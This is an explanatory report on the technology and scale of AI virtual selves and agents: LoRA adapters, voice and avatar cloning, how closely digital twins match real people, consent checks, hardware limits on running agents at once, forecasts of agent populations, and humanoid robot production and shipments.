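In a virtual self, an adapter's extra weights hold some of the person's habits. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to their result:

output = xW + xAB

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and A and B are two narrow tables that training adjusts. Guo and colleagues trained such an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on about 1.16 million tokens of their volunteer's conversations. Based on the model's published dimensions, the adapter has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 7.6 billion in the model, and takes up about 2.5 megabytes. They went through the conversations twice, which would take their two chips roughly ten minutes at 30% of peak speed, though short messages and set-up would add to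 that.

Training can also make a virtual self worse. When Guo and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights instead of adding an adapter, its performance dropped substantially. The adapter reproduced the volunteer's tone and brevity well in everyday chat, but a searchable memory helped more with questions about opinions and preferences, and combining the two gave the best results. When asked about films, the version with only an adapter gave a short, natural answer naming two genres, while the version with only a memory mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* in less personal wording.

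A service with thousands of personal adapters doesn't need a separate replica for each one. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains how requests for different adapters can share a batch. The chips calculate xW for all the requests together, since W is the same for all of them, and then add each request's own xAB. S-LoRA, a system from 2023, showed that this could work for thousands of adapters. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), S-LoRA managed adapters of different sizes and the KV caches in a single pool of memory, and Punica, another early system, ran different adapters quickly in one batch.

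Running many specialised adapters on a shared model is now ordinary practice. *LLMs in Cloud* describes companies that run thousands this way. Their systems can keep compressed adapters in a server's main memory and load the ones likely to be needed onto the chips in advance. *Scute* (2026) reports serving 1,024 customers' adapters from one RTX A6000, a workstation chip, using especially compact kinds of adapter that take up a few megabytes each at most. Conventional adapters of matching accuracy take up 0.34 gigabytes each, so 1,024 of them would need about 350 gigabytes, roughly seven times the chip's memory. Serving 1,024 adapters from one chip does not mean that 1,024 people's virtual selves are talking at once; one of the reported comparisons used eight requests per second.

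Adapters still slow a replica down. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that operators now store a model's weights at lower precision, which speeds up the shared calculation but not the adapters' part, so the adapters take a growing share of each step. Uneven demand is also a problem, because a few adapters get most of the requests. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that moves adapters between servers according to size and demand, which reduced the number of chips needed by up to 50%.

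### Adding a voice and a face

To clone a voice, the maker gives a recording to a speech model already trained on many other speakers. The model converts the recording into a compact description of the voice and can then read any text aloud in that voice. In 2023, Microsoft researchers showed with their VALL-E system that three seconds of speech could be enough for a recognisable imitation. Such a short sample captures only one mood and one recording environment, so the clone may sound flat when it should sound amused or upset, and may reproduce background noise. Training the model further on longer recordings can give a closer match, but takes more of the speaker's time and more computing.

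A video model can animate a face from one photograph. It moves the lips and head to match the speech and estimates whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth or the side of the head. A few minutes of video of the person talking supplies some of the missing detail. A full body that viewers can see from any angle usually requires many cameras, or an artist to build a three-dimensional figure, so it can take days.

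Later copies can reuse the face, but every live session has to generate its own images, so live video costs much more than text. Wellyanto's virtual self sent an average of 14 messages in the ten-minute conversations where it stood in for him. Messages in the study averaged about eight words, so the model wrote roughly 110 words in ten minutes, and the chips could serve other people between messages. A video avatar at 25 frames per second needs 15,000 frames for the same ten minutes, including the time it spends listening, and each frame has to be ready within 40 milliseconds of the last. A thousand simultaneous sessions need 25,000 frames per second. The operator can avoid this cost by recording a video once and showing it to everyone. Drawing a simpler figure on the viewer's own device shifts most of the cost away from the operator.

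An avatar that speaks also has less time to produce a reply. Wellyanto's virtual self took about 25 seconds to respond, partly because its makers added a delay to imitate reading and typing. This was normal in a text chat, where the human players took a median of 26 seconds, but it would be too long for a spoken conversation. A live avatar therefore needs a faster model, or has to start speaking before it has finished composing its answer.

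### How closely the copies match

Peng and colleagues tested whether all that personal information makes a difference. They invited people who had already answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale:

accuracy = 1 − average gap between twin and person / length of the scale

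They also calculated a correlation for each of 164 outcomes to see whether the twins of people who scored high also scored high. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the model was given | Accuracy | Average correlation |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
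| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 75% accuracy is only two percentage points higher than the 73% reached by a model with no information about the person. Two and a half hours of questions improved the correlation, but it was still weak.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's best results were much higher, at 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.590. Their test questions came from the same household survey as the data used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies on unfamiliar topics. This probably explains much of the difference. A twin built with data on someone's job, income and family can predict many of their other answers to a household survey, but those details are less useful for predicting how they would react to something new.

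Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a similar weakness in 12 classic experiments on judgment. In one, which changed only how a choice was worded, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people). But within each version of that experiment, the correlation between individual twins and their originals was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028. Even the highest correlation, 0.26, would at best help a researcher as much as recruiting about 7% more people. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. In a separate test on political attitudes, newer models did better in some respects but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need.

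The most favourable evidence comes from a later revision of Park and colleagues' study, rerun with Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from both interviews and surveys matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a generic twin, given no personal information, 64% of the time. Twins built from demographic facts matched their person 61% of the time and the generic twin 75% of the time. The people themselves repeated their earlier answers 80% of the time. A strong model with good source material can therefore produce a recognisably individual twin, at least for survey answers. In games where people divided real money, however, none of these twins predicted their person's choices better than guessing the group average would have. The twins tended to choose whatever would earn the most, which people often don't do.

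In conversation, whether an avatar passes for the real person depends on who is judging. Guo and colleagues showed judges several replies to the same message, one of them written by the volunteer. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real reply most often. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred some of the artificial replies. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that resembling a human and resembling a particular person are separate achievements, and the strangers could judge only the first.

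Wellyanto and colleagues used friends as judges. Each chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, then chose the one they thought was the real Wellyanto. Judges chose the virtual self over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose Wellyanto over the virtual self in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. Judges also did little better than chance when all the players were human, picking the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so a short text chat with friends is not a very demanding test of a virtual self. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, now well out of date.

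Any match also fades as the person and the copies have different experiences. Brunet suggests that a good copy should be expected to change in the ways the original might have changed, rather than follow the original's path. Two copies with separate memories will also drift apart, and Wellyanto and colleagues describe merging their histories as an open problem.

### Consent and identity checks

A consent check can slow the creation of a virtual self more than any technical step, because the person being copied has to take part. Some voice and avatar services ask that person to read a consent statement aloud or on camera, then compare the recording with the uploaded material. A willing person can do this in minutes. Someone who has only old recordings of another person can't easily provide the statement, although a good enough clone might be able to fake it. The check normally happens once,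 when the service creates the voice or face, and does not cover how many sessions will use it.

Text has no comparable barrier. A persona is ordinary writing, and a service may have no way to tell whether the person it describes agreed to it. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their system needed no training or special hardware. An impostor would not have the personality test or the autobiography, but might not need them to convince strangers. The paper proposes a takedown procedure modelled on copyright law, which would help only after the copy had appeared.

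Consent is even harder to get from the other people in the archive. Wellyanto's messages involved 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to have the messages used. He removed names, kept the raw messages on his own device and destroyed the processed data afterwards. Commercial services can be less careful. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a plugin, released by OpenAI in August 2026, that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. The user chooses to connect the archive, but the other people in the conversations are not notified and can't opt out. The paper argues that messaging platforms should handle consent, since they can notify the other person, respect a refusal and withdraw access later. This would not work for the OpenAI plugin, which reads a copy of the messages stored on the user's computer.

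## How many agents the hardware can run at once

A replica can fill up in two ways. Its chips may have no memory left for another agent's KV cache, or they may already be producing so many tokens that one more agent would slow the others below an acceptable speed. Each limit sets a ceiling:

memory ceiling = (chip memory − weights − working space) / KV cache per agent

throughput ceiling = tokens per second the replica produces / tokens per second each agent needs

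The number of agents a replica can serve is the lower of the memory and throughput ceilings. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents starting together without shared caches, the memory ceiling was lower. Some newer models compress their caches heavily, which makes throughput the lower ceiling.

### Where the two ceilings lie

Both ceilings can be calculated for Kimi K2.6, an open model with one trillion weights, using figures from *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The hardware is a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips, either GB200s or the newer GB300s, with links fast enough for one replica to be spread across all 72. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes of the rack's memory, which totals 13 terabytes with GB200s or 21 with GB300s. Its KV cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, roughly a ninth of what a model built like Llama-3.1-70B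 needs.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the 48,000 racks of this kind sold by the end of 2025 could produce together. Dividing that total by the number of racks, and then by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considered acceptable, gives the throughput ceiling for an average rack. The memory ceiling below is slightly too high because it leaves out working space.

| Context | KV cache per agent | Memory ceiling per rack | Throughput ceiling per rack |
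| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 gigabytes | 57,000 agents | 12,000 agents |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.88 gigabytes | 18,000 agents | 3,600 agents |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 gigabytes | 3,600 agents | 300 agents |

Going from the shortest context to the longest cuts the memory ceiling by a factor of 16, in line with the size of the cache. The throughput ceiling falls by a factor of 40, because a long context slows down both halves of the work. Processing the context takes more arithmetic per token, because of attention. Writing also slows down, because the chips have to read every agent's whole cache for each new token:

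time per token = (bytes of weights + agents × bytes of cache per agent) / memory bandwidth

On a GB200 rack, reading Kimi's weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many agents share the step. Reading the agents' caches takes longer than that once there are about 1,800 agents with 8,000-token contexts, or 112 agents with 128,000-token contexts.

Serving many agents together improves efficiency only up to a point. For short requests, Epoch AI calculated that a rack's total output stops growing at about 870 simultaneous sessions. Beyond that point, the chips are doing arithmetic as fast as they can, and each additional session slows the others. The number of agents the rack can run then depends on the speed the operator promises each one, and halving that speed roughly doubles the number.

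Real hardware runs well below its theoretical speed. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that they fit best when they assumed the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack serving short requests from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The estimate already includes the benefit of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

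The figures in the throughput column are probably too low for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI modelled every request as a single turn, in which the replica reprocesses the whole context for every 1,000 tokens it writes. A replica that has kept an agent's cache needs to process only the new text.

Agents also spend part of their time waiting for tools, and a waiting agent needs no tokens. The demand in the throughput formula is therefore an average:

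tokens per second each agent needs = writing speed × share of time spent writing

In the sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, the median reply is about 150 tokens, and the median wait for a tool is about a second. At 20 tokens per second, such an agent writes for 7.5 seconds and waits for one, so it writes 88% of the time, and the replica can serve about 13% more agents than if they never paused. At 180 tokens per second, the agent writes less than half the time, and the replica can serve more than twice as many agents as it could if they never paused. In Amazon's training campaigns, where sandboxes waited for the model 74–91% of the time, the gain from these pauses would be 10–35%.

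Pauses don't raise the memory limit in the same way. An agent's cache stays in chip memory while a tool runs, unless the operator moves it to cheaper memory or discards it and recomputes it later. That is seldom worthwhile for a one-second pause, but it makes more sense when an agent is waiting for a person to answer, which can take hours. An agent whose cache has been moved or discarded takes up no chip memory.

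### What happens when a rack runs real agent sessions

The benchmark AA-AgentPerf measures capacity directly. In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), published in June, each simulated agent replayed a recorded coding session of up to 200 turns, with the pauses for tools included. The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched for the largest number that still passed. Passing meant that at least three quarters of the requests ran at the target speed or faster and that 95% of them received their first token within a time limit. There were three tiers of service:

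| Tier | Tokens per second for each agent | Limit for the first token |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 | 3 seconds |

NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, while its older H200 chip supported 1.4. At those rates, a rack of 72 GB300s could run about 4,140 agents at once, and a server with eight H200s could run 11.

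These figures are for the slowest tier, for which NVIDIA gives two different speeds. Its technical post with the per-chip counts puts the tiers at 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second. Its other post about the same results gives 20 and 60 for the first two, which matches Artificial Analysis, so 20 is very likely correct. Artificial Analysis confirms in its announcement that the newer generation of chips leads by a wide margin. It presents the counts in charts that it updates as new results arrive, so 57.5 is best read as a launch-day figure.

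The measured 4,140 is close to the 3,600 calculated above for Kimi at a similar context length, though partly by luck. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more weights than Kimi, which should lower the count, but the benchmark allows a slower speed and lets the replica reuse its caches, which should raise it.

The H200's very low agent count probably has more to do with reading speed than with lack of memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each, and eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That leaves about 30 gigabytes for each of the 11 agents, far more than a compressed cache needs. But *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them need at least 21 milliseconds to read all the weights once. At the 30% efficiency found for Kimi's close relative, they need about 70 milliseconds, which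 allows only 14 tokens per second. The server can reach 20 tokens per second with speculative decoding, or by serving so few agents that each step uses only some of the weights, which this type of model allows. A GB300 rack reads the same weights in about 5 milliseconds at that efficiency.

Tuning also accounts for some of the gap. NVIDIA's engineers submitted the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement. The software was also changing fast, and better settings for this model were appearing almost daily.

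Newer results are harder to express as a number of agents. Artificial Analysis has since made total throughput its main measure, replacing the number of agents at a fixed speed. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that its next system, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on recorded agent sessions. NVIDIA made this measurement itself, at 160 tokens per second per user. Multiplying 4,140 by 30 would be a mistake, because a chip's advantage can be much larger at high speed than at 20 tokens per second.

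### Power, and the other processors

An operator with enough chips may still lack the electricity to run them. In the same benchmark, NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. The company's headline is "up to 20x", although these figures differ by a factor of almost 24. The power figures include only the AI chips and their memory, which works out to about 940 watts per GB300. They exclude networking, cooling and the ordinary processors that run everything else.

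Dean allowed 1,700 watts for each B200, a slightly earlier chip, including its share of the data centre's power use. If the GB300 needed the same amount, a megawatt would power about 590 chips running about 34,000 agents, a little over half the benchmark's figure. A one-gigawatt data centre could then run about 34 million such agents.

The world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That much power could have run about 340 million agents at once if all of it had gone to GB300s running agents. The actual number would have been lower, because many of the chips were older and less efficient, and companies were using a lot of them for training and other work.

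The benchmark also leaves out the machines that run the agents' tools. It replaces each tool call with a delay, so it can't detect a shortage of ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* explains that supporting more agents is of little use if the AI chips sit idle waiting for the processors that run programs and search databases. Limaye's single server held the control programs of 1,500 agents, so three such servers might be enough for the 4,140 agents on one GB300 rack. Coding agents that compile and test large programs would need considerably more servers.

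### Forecasts made before agents were common

People were estimating the number of AI systems that could run at once well before anyone had a benchmark for it. The blog post *Counting AGIs* (2024) reviews several attempts to forecast the population of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. They rest on one idea, that a company can use the chips that trained a model to run copies of it afterwards:

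population = computing power available / computing power needed per copy

The researcher Tom Davidson estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. He assumed that training had taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. Writing one token takes about 10¹² operations, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens per second each. He expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

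Davidson's method calculates the throughput ceiling with no allowance for memory. It also assumes that chips are as efficient when generating output as they are in training, which is generous, because much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle during generation while they wait for memory. Other forecasts were higher. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, forecast perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", assuming that better algorithms would keep the cost of running the best models roughly constant as the models improved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected millions of instances by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

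Dean's forecast, written for the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, does include memory. He imagined a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes, and after a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes would remain for caches, enough for 440 copies. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. The operator could also spread each replica of the model over ten chips and have it serve only ten copies. The same thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second, with about one-fifteenth of the total output.

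Dean expected a leading company to choose something in between. By his calculations, it would run 300,000 copies early in 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, at 230 to 430 tokens per second. His summary rounds the later figure up to about a million. All of these copies would do AI research inside the company, using 6% of its computing power. Dean calls the allocation of computing power a best guess. The forecast also depends on a chip he projected himself and on the scenario's very rapid progress in AI.

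### Seven million "digital workers" at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it would take 7 million people to match the output of OpenAI's hardware on tasks its models could already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate is in "digital workers", each equal to the work one person does in an eight-hour day, and doesn't give the number of sessions running at any moment.

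Epoch AI's staff first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced in a day, using two methods. One started from the hardware. They estimated that OpenAI ran its models on chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, this gave roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other method started from use. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter more for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

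The second step converts tokens into working days, and here too Epoch AI used two methods:

| Basis of the conversion | Tokens matching one working day | Digital workers |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for timed tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The first row assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million. This treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought. The second row avoids that assumption by using software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million. The 7 million figure is a median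 from both methods, and the range is wide largely because it is hard to decide what a token is worth.

Epoch AI compared this with an older approach, which divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain does. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, 10²⁵ operations a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. Because those brains would run around the clock, they would do the work of roughly 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 20.

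Spread over a day, the same 19 trillion tokens come to 220 million per second, or 22 million copies at Davidson's rate of ten tokens per second. He had forecast 3 million copies for GPT-5, but he counted only the chips that trained the model, while Epoch AI counted all the chips that OpenAI used to run its models.

The 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. A later analysis by Epoch AI puts the figure at about 1.7 million, based on the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed. If nothing else had changed, the estimate of 7 million would rise to about 11 million. That increase is small compared with the estimate's range, whose upper end is 750 times its lower end, and changes in the models since GPT-5 could affect the estimate more.

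### An estimate from the supply of memory chips

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), at the same institute, estimated the number of agents more directly in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated the total number of chips, in GB300-equivalents, from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because a shortage of this fast memory inside AI chips limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

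They concluded that this hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of 2026. It could support about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

Li and Bye also express these numbers as full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works 40:

employees matched in hours = agents × 168 / 40 = agents × 4.2

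The 1.9 billion agents would therefore work as many hours as 8 billion people. For frontier models, the estimate is the equivalent of 140 million to 700 million employees, which corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. These comparisons count only hours, not how fast or how well the agents work.

If the 1.9 billion figure is based on the benchmark's 57.5 agents per chip, it implies about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each chip would then run only one to five agents using the frontier models, so much of the gap between the two estimates would come from how much hardware each model needs. At 1,700 watts each, 33 million chips would need about 56 gigawatts, more than five times what the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. Li and Bye acknowledge that constraints such as data centre construction could delay the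 use of the hardware.

These figures count the agents that could run if the hardware did nothing else. But companies also need chips to train models and run experiments, and someone has to be willing to pay for the agents. Li and Bye calculated that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers, those customers would be spending $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, between a fifth and two fifths of that amount. If prices fall, the same money would pay for more agents.

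### How many agents people will want

Demand already looked likely to exceed supply in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI estimated the demand from software engineers, the heaviest users. The average Meta employee used about 1 million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers had a daily budget of $300, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi. An agent writing nonstop at 35 tokens per second produces 3 million a day, so the average Meta employee used about a third of one agent's output, and an Apple engineer with that budget could keep about eight agents running.

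If every engineer who uses AI daily did the same, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, or roughly 6 million to 115 million nonstop agents. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips could have run 14 million such agents using Kimi with 128,000-token contexts, or 170 million with 25,000-token contexts. So a shortage was possible with the longer contexts but not with the shorter ones. Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4 times a year and demand around 10 times. The demand estimate is much less certain because it comes from total token counts that don't distinguish large models from small ones.

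A shortage of computing would raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, more of which can run on the same chips. In October 2026, two analysts from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis told Kantrowitz, in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Li and Bye wrote that month that the chips on order could lead to either a shortage or a glut, with more agents than there is work for.

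Looking further ahead, Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats demand as the main limit. He defines a digital mind by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether it is conscious. He counts digital minds by the roles users see, so one replica acting as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds.

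Shiller projected demand and supply separately. For demand, he estimated how many people would adopt each of several possible uses, including friends, therapists, employees and robot pets. For supply, he projected the growth of computing power and assumed that a small share of it, 0.01% in the moderate case, would go to digital minds.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate case |
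| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion |

He says in his summary that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, which is earlier than these medians suggest. If growth is steady between 2030 and 2035, median demand would pass 100 million only towards the end of 2033 and 200 million during 2034. The summary's date fits better with his optimistic supply case, which reaches 508 million in 2030.

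Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit for most of the uses he considers. He based the supply column on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the same chips would support fewer minds if they ran a more capable model. But the digital minds need not run all the time. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so one continuously running session could in principle serve 28 of them in turn. If all 253 million digital minds in the median for 2035 were virtual friends, they would need about 9 million sessions at once on average, and more at busy times of day. That is well below the capacity that Li and Bye calculate for chips made by the end of 2027.

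Shiller's estimate appears to conflict with Epoch AI's warning of a shortage mostly because the two include different things. Much of the demand for tokens in 2026 came from coding and similar work, and Shiller leaves out systems that do such work without a lasting personality or goals of their own. Personal uses make up most of his median estimate, and they tend to grow with the human population because few people want hundreds of virtual friends. The very large numbers in his upper range come mainly from digital employees and characters in simulations, whose numbers aren't tied to the human population in this way.

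## Why robots multiply more slowly

One GB300 chip can run more than 50 agents, but a company has to build, test, deliver and install each robot before the robot can work. This is one reason to expect, as Shiller does, that robots will make up only a small share of digital minds.

### What one more robot requires

A robot's parts have to be made before it can be assembled. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape), used to cut parts with computer-controlled machine tools, a slow and expensive process. For its current model it switched to injection moulding and die casting, in which a machine forces plastic or molten metal into a mould. Parts that once took a week to make now take less than 20 seconds, according to El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026). The moulds have to be made first, so this method pays off only for large numbers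 of robots.

A robot maker may also find that nobody sells the parts it needs. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* reports that Elon Musk has said almost every component of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is new and has no supply chain yet.

Figure's assembly line has more than 150 linked workstations and over 50 inspection points, according to DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı*. Finished robots then go through more than 80 tests, including squats and running, meant to expose parts that would fail early. Just over 80% of the robots pass at the end of the line on the first attempt, and the rest need more work.

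In April 2026 Figure announced that it had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour within four months. The hourly rate applies only while the line is running, and the company expected to make 55 robots that week. Even running nonstop at that rate, it would make 8,760 robots a year, short of its target of 12,000.

A finished robot can be delivered quickly. AGIBOT, a Shanghai company that has become the largest maker of humanoids, delivered its 15,000th robot on the day it left the production line, according to 叶 (2026), in *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势*. The customer was Longcheer, which makes tablet computers in Nanchang, China.

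Installation at the same customer took much longer. AGIBOT's robots first arrived at the Nanchang factory in December 2025, for tests of how well they could load and unload tablets and handle conditions there. By May 2026, eight of them were working on the line. Over six days in June, they processed more than 17,500 tablets with a reported success rate of 99.99%. A second factory of the same kind should take less time, because AGIBOT can reuse much of what it learned at the first.

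Robots must also be made safe to work near people, because a heavy machine can injure them. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, is less helpful for a robot on two legs, which may fall on someone. (The model at Longcheer has wheels.) The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids, along with the high cost of training and maintenance and the lack of a strong business case. The federation, an industry body that compiles the standard statistics on robots, also notes that humanoids often still need a person to operate them remotely, and in those cases adding robots means adding operators.

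Once installed, a robot needs repairs and regular charging. Figure's current model has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about five hours, so it uses roughly 460 watts. Based on the numbers in the previous section, an agent on a GB300 chip accounts for about 30 watts of a data centre's power.

Prices are falling, though unevenly. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that the average humanoid cost about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and just under $30,000 a year later. But *IDC report* (CGTN, 2026) gives IDC's totals for all of 2025 as $440 million for 18,000 robots, or about $24,000 each. The average evidently fell and then rose, probably because the mix of small and full-size robots changed. The cheapest robots cost far less. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*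 (Zhang, 2026) reports that PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, sells personal robots from 19,999 yuan, about $3,000.

The buyer of a robot also pays for installation, repairs and electricity. An agent has no purchase price, only a running cost. At the token prices in Epoch AI's example of Apple's engineers, an agent running on Kimi and writing nonstop costs about $36 a day, so the price of one average humanoid would pay for more than two years of the agent's work.

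### How many robots there are

Most robots at work today don't look like people. About 5 million industrial robots, typically mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble, were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024, and China accounted for 354,000. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for moving goods.

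Humanoids are far less common, and counts of them differ. According to TechNode (2026), the research firms IDC and Omdia estimated 2025 shipments at about 18,000 and about 13,000 respectively. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales. Its count excludes consumer and military robots but includes robots without legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. According to the federation's announcement, the count also excludes robots under 140 centimetres tall.

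That announcement describes the 7,000 as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. However, the federation's secretary general told Reuters that many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies using the robots to collect training data for AI models. Fewer than 7,000 were therefore doing productive work. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, had at most a few dozen robots in each plant.

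Even a single company's output is uncertain. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) credits Unitree, AGIBOT's main rival, with more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while Omdia counted 4,200.

The estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 are all much higher than those for a year earlier, but they still differ. IDC counted nearly 25,000 and Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

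| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | Humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | Over 30,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | About 16,000 (implied by its growth forecast) | Over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – |
| International Federation of Robotics (professional use only) | 7,000 | – |

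These are robots that makers shipped or sold, and many of them don't do work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do. IDC found that 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13% and warehouses and logistics at 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The research firms may be using different categories, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer.

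Company targets and forecasts are higher still. UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised its full-year target for one product line to 5,000. Counterpoint Research expects total shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, and Bank of America expects 90,000. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 and by June expected 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

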